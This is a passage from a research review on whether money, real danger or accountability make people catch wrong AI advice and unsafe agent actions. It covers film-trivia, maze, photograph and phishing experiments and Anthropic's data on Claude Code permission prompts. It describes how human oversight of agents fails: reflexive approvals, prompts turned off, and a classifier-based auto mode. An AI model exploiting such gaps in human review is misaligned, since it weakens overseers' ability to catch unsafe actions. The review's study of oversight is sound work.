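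The benefit of looking things up is also less certain than Panizza and colleagues' overall result suggests. They tested a pop-up that advised people to search for information about a source and to look beyond the first few results. The pop-up increased the use of these techniques more than money did, but with unfamiliar sources it raised the share of correct answers only from 64.6% to 66.2%, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the techniques accounted for only about 0.8 of the 6.6 percentage points that the bonus added. Their measure counted only people who reported using both techniques, so it missed simpler searches. Even so, much of the gain may have come from reading the post more carefully.

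The results suggest that a bonus should help an overseer who can open the log, compare the agent's summary with the files and run a test, because it gives her a reason to do so. If she sees only a polished summary, a larger bonus may lead her to reread it without finding anything wrong. No experiment in this group tested people checking an agent's actions, so this prediction still needs a direct test.

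Paying people for accuracy can also work less well when they have another goal at the same time. In Rathje and colleagues' second experiment, which had 998 participants, the researchers paid some people first for identifying headlines that their political allies would like, and then for judging accuracy. Each person's score was the number of true headlines they believed minus the number of false ones. This group averaged 2.4, compared with 3.0 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.0 for people with no bonus. Its difference from the unpaid group could be due to chance. Reviewers who earn a bonus for catching unsafe actions while their managers press them to clear a queue may face a similar conflict.

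## Do stakes stop people from accepting wrong AI advice?

Small stakes make people reject more of an AI system's wrong advice, but people still accept much of it. Most experiments in this section vary payment while people work with AI, so they are the most direct evidence on the question. The size of the payment seems to matter less than what it rewards and how easily people can find out that the advice is wrong.

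### Ten cents on a film question

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always say that they did not know. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in written text, so the model's answers were nearly always made up. Accepting them was therefore almost always a mistake, whereas accepting advice without much thought could have been sensible if it had usually been right.

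In the first two experiments, nothing depended on the answers. People without AI said they did not know 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in the other. For people who could ask the model, the figures were 6% and 3%. (The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests in the first experiment, so the researchers used recorded replies from then on.)

The other three experiments added stakes for about half of the participants. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. These sums were small, but not trivial relative to the basic fee of £0.30.

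| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once (812 people) | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Stakes explained once | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question (843 people) | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminder with every question | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
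| Reminder, automatic advice (853 people) | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Reminder, automatic advice | Always shown | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When people had AI advice, stakes raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in each comparison. Most of the remaining answers were wrong. When the advice appeared automatically, for example, stakes cut the share of wrong answers from 92% to 79%. People in the same experiment who had neither AI nor stakes gave wrong answers only 38% of the time, so taking the advice away would have prevented far more errors than stakes did. With a reminder on every question, people who could ask the model would also lose more money under the payment rule, an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the model.

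Stakes worked partly because people asked for advice less often. With reminders, participants consulted the model on about 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without stakes. They must also have rejected some of the advice they saw, because correct answers doubled even when they couldn't avoid seeing the advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. Someone who asked a stronger chatbot might have done well, since the leading models the researchers tried were often right about every film but one. But if the money had led many people to search, stakes should have raised accuracy among people without AI, and they did not in the two experiments with reminders. Participants more probably relied on memory or guessed.

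Because the model was almost always wrong, we can't tell whether stakes made people better at judging advice or just more distrustful of it. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have done well in these experiments but would do badly with a reliable assistant.

### Why the researchers' prediction failed

Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI advice to blunt the effect of stakes. Someone who could lose 10 cents should be readier to admit ignorance, but they thought that a fluent answer on the screen might tempt her to commit herself anyway. They registered this prediction before each of the three experiments and tested it with an equation:

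share of "I don't know" = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × stakes + *d* × (AI × stakes)

The variables "AI" and "stakes" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The effect of stakes is *c* without AI and *c* + *d* with it, so *d* would be negative if AI weakened that effect. The three estimates of *d* were −0.034, −0.028 and +0.012, and the true value could easily be zero in each case. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about nine percentage points without AI and about six with it. AI lowered that share by 30 points or more, with or without money at stake.

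The failed prediction is only weak evidence that AI leaves the effect of stakes intact. When the researchers explained the stakes just once, the money had no reliable effect on "I don't know" answers in either group, so there was little effect for AI to reduce. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, the margin of error around *d* runs from about −0.11 to +0.05, so AI could have halved the effect of stakes without the experiment detecting it.

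In both experiments with reminders, stakes led people to give more correct answers when they had AI, but not when they didn't. People without AI were presumably already giving the answers they knew. People with AI had been replacing some of the answers they knew with ones the model made up, so they had room to improve.

Participants' confidence helps explain why so few of them declined to answer. In the experiment that measured it, people with both AI advice and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people with stakes alone. If a right answer earns *G* and a wrong one costs *L*, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 50% when both amounts are 10 cents. Someone who believes she is 73.5% likely to be right should therefore answer rather than say "I don't know", even with money at stake.

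Raising both amounts to $1,000 would leave the threshold at 50%, so it could help only by making her doubt the advice or look for better evidence. Raising the loss alone to 30 cents would move the threshold to 75%, slightly above the average confidence of people with AI. But real participants don't follow the formula closely. Those without AI declined to answer only 21% of the questions despite their low confidence.

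### When people can check the advice

Most people can't verify the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking harder. Payment seems to have had more effect in other experiments, where participants could find the AI system's mistakes with some work.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In one of its five studies, 114 people had to find which of four exits led out of each of 16 large mazes. A simulated AI system suggested an exit for each maze and was wrong for four of them. To vary the benefit of checking, the study paid each person a bonus of one cent per correct answer for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. The larger bonus could add up to $4, as much as the fee in most of the other studies.

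People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth one cent. The paper reports the difference as a model estimate of 0.93 (range 0.41 to 1.46), not in percentages. The size of its other estimates suggests that the scale is log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion). If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents, with a range of 19% to 40%.

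Making the suggestion easier to check had a larger effect. Half of the participants saw the AI system's suggested route drawn on the maze, and wrong routes always passed through a wall. On the same scale, drawing the route would reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions from 50% to about 8%. In a separate exploratory study, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in a different colour, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. Enke and colleagues similarly found that wording their reasoning problems more clearly helped participants in Nairobi more than making the bonus a hundred times larger.

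The maze study has no group with flat pay, so the difference may come partly from people who thought one cent was not worth the effort. Each participant also worked for both bonuses and could save effort for the better-paid mazes. An overseer whose decisions all carried the same high stakes could not save effort this way.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball question. For most of them, they could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first of three experiments, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

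In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected after consulting the assistant | 12.4% | 7.8% |
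| Correct when the assistant was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the assistant was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on one problem without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

These participants became more suspicious of wrong advice and also better at telling it from right advice. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a detection and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. This estimate is rough because it pools different people and problems and leaves out everyone who didn't consult the assistant. People with the bonus and feedback still followed wrong advice 58% of the time.

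Much of the improvement was not specific to AI advice, since accuracy on the problem that participants solved alone rose by 22 percentage points, more than the 15-point gain when the assistant was wrong. Most of the assistant's influence also remained. Accuracy was 38 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice when participants had no bonus or feedback, and 36 points higher when they had both.

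Shaw and Nave can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, since the same people received both. Feedback may have mattered more, because participants who followed bad advice found out at once and could be warier on the next problem. People overseeing AI agents may not get such feedback.

How an AI system presents its help also affects how far people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also had an AI fact-checker. The researchers varied the kind of help but not the payments. Workers relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence led to more appropriate trust.

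Unlike the film experiments, this study used an AI fact-checker that was usually right. It agreed with the researchers' reference answers on 87.7% of sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. A bonus for accuracy would therefore give workers a good reason to follow the fact-checker most of the time, including on some sentences where it is wrong.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

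Holstein and colleagues split 180 people equally among three pay schemes, which paid them for different things but had the same maximum of £1.80. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI system's answer and confidence level. They could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves on a new screen that didn't show the AI's advice.

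Under the standard scheme, every right answer earned £0.06. The fixed-bonus scheme paid £0.03 for a right answer and another £0.03 if the participant had chosen to solve the problem. The targeted scheme also paid £0.03 for a right answer, but its bonus for solving the problem was £0.06 and applied only when the AI system's confidence was low.

| Measure | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
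|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, overall | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people were better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where the AI was better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
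| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI system's answer, including when they should have. With the fixed bonus, acceptance on the photographs that suited the AI system best fell from 73% to 30%, but accuracy on those photographs rose slightly. This may be because many participants chose to solve the problem and then gave the same answer as the AI system, as the last row of the table shows. Some said they did this to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the advice.

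The acceptance figures therefore measure which button people pressed and overstate how far they stopped using the advice. The overall averages probably also overstate the change, because Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose choices varied less, which would include anyone who almost never accepted an answer. A simple average across the three kinds of photograph (the third suited people and the AI system equally well) gives acceptance rates of about 48% for standard pay, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted bonus.

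The targeted bonus looks more promising, because accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% on the photographs where people had the advantage. Holstein and colleagues report that this gain is statistically significant, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and by an ordinary calculation a difference that small between two groups of 60 people could be due to chance. The differences in overall accuracy are even smaller. The evidence for the large fall in acceptance is much stronger.

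The targeted bonus also slowed people down, to an average of 23.6 completed photographs, compared with 25.4 under standard pay and 26.9 with the fixed bonus. Because the bonus appears only when the AI system's confidence is low, it depends on that confidence being low when the system is likely to be wrong. It gives people no extra reason to examine a confident mistake, and the wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments was always confident.

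### A bonus that nobody earned

One experiment found that a much larger bonus had no significant effect, but it was a weak test. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

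All participants received £18.16 for about an hour's work, and half were told they could earn another £6. The offer had no significant effect on how often they were right or how much they believed the model. After questioning the model, participants in both groups combined gave the right answer 71% of the time. They would have done better to accept its original answers, 75% of which were right.

However, the £6 bonus rewarded participants' questioning strategies rather than right answers. After the experiment, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. The participant earned the bonus only if this raised the model's accuracy from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody earned it, although one person's conversations raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%.

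A participant could therefore answer all four questions correctly and receive nothing extra. She also couldn't tell, while questioning the model, whether her approach would later help a machine with other questions. In Smith's terms, the payment was barely salient for the behaviour the researchers measured. All participants were eligible for the bonus, and only their knowledge of it differed. The result is therefore poor evidence about the effect of paying £6 for correct answers.

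In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. People who first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers were also more accurate when its original answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. A stake on correct answers might have led more people to probe for contradictions, but this experiment did not offer one.

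### Stakes can also increase reliance

People with more to gain sometimes follow AI advice more closely. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues gave almost 1,500 people a price estimation task with advice from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in tournaments. Both incentives led people to spend longer on the task and rely more on the advice.

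*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI* by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, an earlier summary of the experiment, contrasts this result with the studies by Arkes and Ashton, in which paid participants put their effort into second-guessing a useful aid. The results are compatible if stakes mainly make people try harder to be right. People would then follow the advice more or less often depending on how good they believe it is. This explanation also fits Holstein and colleagues' model, in which larger stakes favour whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI system. An overseer with a lot to lose might rely more on a system she trusts, and so accept its occasional mistakes more often.

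### Comparing the payments

The table leaves out Jain and colleagues, who did not compare payments, and Greiner and colleagues, who measured reliance on advice in general rather than wrong advice specifically.

| Study | Size of stake | What earned it | How people could find a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Up to 60 cents won or lost | Right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones | Mostly from memory | 5 to 7 points more correct answers with AI |
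| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per answer instead of 1 cent | Right answers | Solving the maze or tracing a route | Less acceptance of wrong suggestions |
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents per answer and a lottery | Right answers, with feedback | Solving the problem | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% |
| Holstein and colleagues | Up to £1.80 in every scheme | Right answers, with extra for choosing to solve | Studying the photograph | Much less acceptance, little change in accuracy |
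| Recchia and colleagues | £6 | A strategy that helped the model on new questions | Questioning the model | No significant change |

The largest single bonus had no detectable effect, but it was also the one least closely tied to correct answers. Only Vasconcelos and colleagues compared a small bonus for correct answers with a larger one, so these studies provide almost no evidence of how the effect grows with the stake. No participant risked a sum large enough to matter to them the next day.

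Vasconcelos and colleagues, as well as Shaw and Nave, found the clearest reductions in acceptance of wrong advice, in both cases on tasks that participants could solve by patient thought alone. Ease of checking is a plausible but unproven explanation for the studies' different results, because the studies also differ in how often the AI system was wrong and whether participants got feedback.

All of these experiments tested how people respond to AI advice, not AI actions. A wrong answer cost participants a small sum at most and harmed nobody else. They also received bad advice often, on a quarter of the mazes and nearly all of the film questions. None of them had to decide whether to stop an AI agent's next action after watching it take similar actions safely many times.

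## Do people take more care when the danger itself is real?

People seem to take more care when they believe a danger is real, but mostly after someone has pointed it out to them. Instead of a bonus, the experiments below put at risk participants' bank accounts, strangers' passwords, live animals, or participants' own standing with someone who would ask them to explain themselves. Few of the experiments involve AI, and several are small.

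### Logging in with one's own password

Computer security researchers often give participants an invented account and a role to play, so that nobody risks a real password. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether this setup makes people less careful in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, most of them students, and paid them $25 each. Nineteen played a doctor doing his banking. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions included a paragraph about how much he wanted to protect his password. The other 28 used their own accounts.

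Participants logged in several times to look up small details, such as whether the number of pennies in the account was odd or even. After one normal login, the researchers added a more obvious sign each time that the site was fake. First, they removed the lock icon and the "https" in the address, which indicate an encrypted connection. Next, they replaced the customer's chosen picture, which the bank displays to prove its site is genuine, with a notice about an upgrade. Finally, they showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway.

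| Group | Lock icon missing | Chosen picture missing | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Role play, with the paragraph on security | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The totals shrink because the researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm. In the two role-playing groups combined, 63% went past the warning, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues scored participants by how many signs they ignored before first refusing to log in. The own-account group was more careful than the role-players by this measure, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if playing a role made no difference.

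That result depends on combining the two role-playing groups, however. The group that read the paragraph about protecting the password did slightly worse than the plain role-play group. The fairer comparison is with the plain role-play group alone, and there the own-account group's advantage could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.184). The researchers also left out three own-account participants who said they had entered their passwords after the warning, although the software had recorded no entry. Counting all three would raise the share of the own-account group who went ahead from 36% to 44%.

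Having a real account at risk made no difference when the only sign of danger was a missing icon. All 27 people using their own accounts typed in their passwords. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because three participants later mentioned the lock or "https" when explaining their reaction to another sign. The groups differed at the full-page warning, which nobody could overlook and needed no expertise to understand. Real risk seems to have affected whether people heeded a danger more than whether they noticed one. But the experiment included no false warnings, so the own-account group may have been more willing to stop at any warning, true or false.

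A field study by Jagatic and colleagues, which Schechter and colleagues describe, also suggests that real risk does little to make unsuspecting people more careful. University students, who had real accounts to lose, received fake emails designed to obtain their login details, without knowing they were in a study. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address.

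### Objections to the bank experiment

Patrick (2007) liked the research but argued in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* that it overstates how often people ignore warnings in everyday life. Participants tend to guess what a researcher wants and try to provide it. The recruiting flyers had asked people to help "make online banking better", and participants who refused to log in could not complete the task. Students in a university classroom may also defer to the people running the session, and people who have already taken a small risk may accept a larger one more readily.

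These pressures applied to all three groups, so they are a better reason to doubt the 36% figure than the gap between real and invented accounts.

Patrick also thought that the study had lost its most cautious people. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and another five said they could not remember their login details, which may have been a polite excuse. Forgetting a password would presumably stop only people who had to use their own accounts. If some of those five were in fact being cautious, the own-account group lost careful members that the other groups kept, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. A few role-players also logged in to their own accounts by mistake and stayed in the role-playing group, which would narrow the measured gap further.

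His last objection was that nobody had checked whether participants felt at risk. In a comment below the post, a colleague of one of the researchers replied that customers' failure to sense the danger was the point of the study, not a flaw in its method. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. A bank wants to know what its customers do, whether or not they feel at risk, but anyone studying how fear of a real loss affects behaviour has to confirm that participants felt some fear.

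### A job the developers believed was real

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues earlier asked 40 computer science students to program the registration page of a university social network. Half received no instruction about security, and none of those 20 stored users' passwords safely. Of the 28 students across both halves who did not store passwords safely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer.

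Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer, built a website for the invented company, and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of its photo-sharing service. Only one freelancer later said he had suspected a study. The table counts a first submission as secure if it used any form of hashing, which scrambles passwords in a way meant to be hard to reverse.

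| Instruction | Students who knew it was a study | Freelancers hired for an apparently real job |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0 of 20 secure | 4 of 22 secure |
| Asked for secure storage | 12 of 20 secure | 13 of 21 secure |

The difference between none and four could be due to chance (*P* = 0.12), and with groups this small the researchers could have detected only a large effect. The freelancers also had eight years of programming experience on average and a slightly different task, so the four secure submissions may be due more to experience than to the job seeming real. Asking for security made a much larger difference than the belief that real users would depend on the code.

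Many freelancers thought that the client was responsible for security and should ask for it in the job description. One wrote, "If you want, I can store the encrypted password." A leak would have done little direct harm to him or the client, because the passwords belonged to the site's future users. In that respect, the freelancers resemble an overseer who guards other people's data and whose employer has told her only to get the work done.

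Lack of skill was a separate problem. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 18 freelancers to add security to work they had already submitted. Twelve then used hashing, so they had been able to do it all along. The other six chose methods the researchers did not count as secure, including Base64, which rewrites text in a form that anyone can convert back. One freelancer believed Base64 would be very hard to decrypt. A bigger danger would not have led him to a secure method, because he thought he was already using one.

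The researchers offered some freelancers €100 and others €200. Half of the first submissions at the higher fee were secure, compared with 30% at the lower one, but this difference could be due to chance. Neither fee depended on whether the submission was secure. Still, freelancers seemed to regard security as extra work that called for more pay. When the job description asked for security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200.

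### Shocks to mice

In both the bank and the freelance studies, people had to notice a problem before they could act on it. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants about the problem. Each of 192 students at Ghent University saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

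In the hypothetical version, 34% of people declined to press the button, compared with 16% when the mice were in front of them. Declining meant that five mice would be shocked instead of one. The paper does not describe random assignment to the two versions, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although both came from the same pool of students.

The students had also answered ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Each extra point of approval, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a student would say she would redirect the imagined shock. With real mice, neither approval nor measures of empathy or antisocial tendencies reliably predicted the choice. However, students who were more accepting of sacrifice in the written dilemmas doubted their decision less and were less uncomfortable with it.

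The mouse study does not show that hypothetical answers never predict conduct. No student faced both versions of the mouse dilemma, so the answers that failed to predict the choice about mice came from written stories about human deaths. The students with real mice had answered the stories one or two weeks earlier, while the others answered them just before the imagined mouse dilemma and may have wanted to seem consistent. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared real and hypothetical dilemmas in several earlier studies. Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions.

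Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask overseers whether they would block an action. The freelancers' answers are another reason, since 14 of the 30 who said they store passwords securely without being told to had first submitted insecure code.

Real consequences do not always make people kinder than they predict. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when they only imagined it and had no money to lose by refusing.

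### When participants half believe

Many of the students doubted that the mice would be hurt. In a debriefing where they also learned the truth, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would follow, and 12 said they had been completely certain. Hindsight may have inflated these figures. Most students said they had felt very uncomfortable, and only four of the 12 said they had not felt uncomfortable. Leaving out the 12 did not change the results, which also did not depend on how much students doubted the shock.

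Doubt about whether the shock was real may have mattered little in this dilemma because it lowers the expected harm of both choices by the same proportion. Someone who gives the shock a 45% chance of being real still expects five times as much harm from shocking five mice as from shocking one.

An overseer's decision to check is different, because doubt reduces the expected harm without reducing the effort. If *q* is her belief that a command is live, checking is worthwhile when

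*p* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

In the earlier example, with one unsafe action in a thousand and a check that took 50 cents' worth of her time, checking paid off once the possible loss exceeded $625. With *q* at 0.45, the loss has to exceed about $1,390. A participant who half believes in a danger may therefore check no more than someone who fully believes in a danger less than half as large. A study with a staged danger may find no effect because participants didn't believe the danger was real.

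### Having to answer for the result

An overseer can also have something at stake when she has to justify her actions to someone. Psychologists have studied this kind of accountability mainly in flight simulations with automated aids. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which she follows the aid even though better evidence contradicts it.

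Both errors are common when nothing is at stake. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 undergraduates kept a moving target centred on a screen while also watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. It also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.9. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events than those without it, because it was usually right.

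Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told people using an automated aid that they would have to justify their performance. Automation bias fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What an overseer has to justify therefore probably matters. A manager who asks reviewers to account for the length of the queue gives them a reason to approve quickly, and possibly no reason to check.

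Professionals responded differently to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots used to highly automated cockpits flew airline-type scenarios. Making them accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

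The pilots' result has at least two explanations. Working pilots already answer for their flying, so a researcher's request may have added little. Or conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel responsible and to check their instruments, in which case persuading a careless pilot that she is accountable might not make her check. The researchers ran the comparison after seeing the data, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

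Accountability may also help people most when a decision aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students performed a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

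*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) describes a study closer to modern AI, in which 40 people worked alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more resources with the agent. Their task was to cooperate with the agent, so the extra time doesn't show that they would have caught more of its mistakes.

People who must justify a decision also have a reason to choose what their audience will like. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. If a reviewer's employer is enthusiastic about an AI agent, following the agent's advice may be easier to defend than overruling it.

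There is even less evidence on current AI agents. None of the studies by Yan, Tang and colleagues, and Anthropic had a comparison group who believed that missing an unsafe action would damage something they cared about.

### Is a real danger just a larger payment?

None of these experiments compared a real danger with a bonus of equal value, so the evidence is only indirect. Real danger and bonuses seem to fail in the same situations. Using their real accounts did not make bank customers react to a missing lock icon, and working on an apparently real job did not teach freelancers how to protect a password. A bonus worth a month's income also did little for students in Nairobi who lacked the right method.

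People learn about bonuses and real dangers in different ways. An experimenter can announce a bonus and remind participants of it before every decision, but most real dangers come unannounced, so the overseer has to recognise them before they can affect what she does. A bank balance of thousands of dollars may therefore influence her less than a clearly stated bonus of 50 cents, until she sees a warning that her next click could put that money at risk.

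Once people recognise a danger, it can also change what they want. The students facing the mice chose differently from students who only imagined the scene, even though they had nothing to gain or lose personally and no hidden fact to discover. Harm to others may therefore raise *w*, the value an overseer places on doing the job properly. Unlike the expected value of a bonus, *w* need not shrink when unsafe actions are rare, so real danger could be more effective than money against rare threats, though no experiment here tested that.

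People facing real danger often also have real reasons to go ahead. Schechter and colleagues point out that people doing their own banking may be keener to log in than the study's participants were, for example because a bill is due. A developer working on a live database usually has a deadline, which may matter more to her than the small chance of disaster.

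## How well do people oversee systems where the stakes are already real?

People who oversee systems with real consequences still miss dangers, and some choose not to look. Records of their work seldom show whether they would miss even more with nothing at stake, because hardly anyone does the same job with and without real stakes. Radiologists come closest to doing so, since researchers can ask them to reread old scans when no patient is waiting for the result.

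### Approving commands on real projects

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Unlike the paid testers, these users are doing their own work, so a bad command can do real damage. Anthropic thinks the high rate means many of them approve by reflex. That may be true, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Suppose one command in a thousand is unsafe, and two users refuse safe commands equally often. If one catches every unsafe command and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate is therefore almost no help in estimating how many unsafe commands users catch.

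The 97% also leaves out commands that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code with prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. People who dislike checking therefore contribute fewer prompts to the average. According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely because they were tired of prompts. Turning prompts off can be sensible in a disposable copy of a project, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions with prompts off gave the agent access to anything valuable.

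Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude submits for approval. The same project is at risk whether they are reviewing a plan or a command, so the size of the possible loss can't fully explain the difference. Poor plans are more common than dangerous commands, and they waste the user's time the same day. If 39% of plans need changing and each bad one would waste 20 minutes, careful reading saves up to 7.8 minutes per plan on average. Reading a command that has a one in a thousand chance of causing a five-hour repair saves at most 18 seconds on average. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe actions either.

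Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the commands.

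Those percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 10,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in six, all of them flagged. If the system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The system could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if it reacts to dangerous commands that the classifier has already blocked. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged or unflagged sessions, so readers can't rule this out.

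Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on live infrastructure may keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, as Anthropic recommends, and her sessions would contain more serious accidents however carefully she reviewed each action. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones. Even without these problems, the comparison couldn't show the effect of stakes, because it compares people with a classifier and both groups of users had real projects at risk.

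### Scientists checking an agent's analysis

Experts whose job is to find an agent's mistakes can catch errors that a check of the final answer would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing how well coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex perform ordinary laboratory tasks. They ran the agents under set conditions, then examined the results and logs instead of watching continuously.

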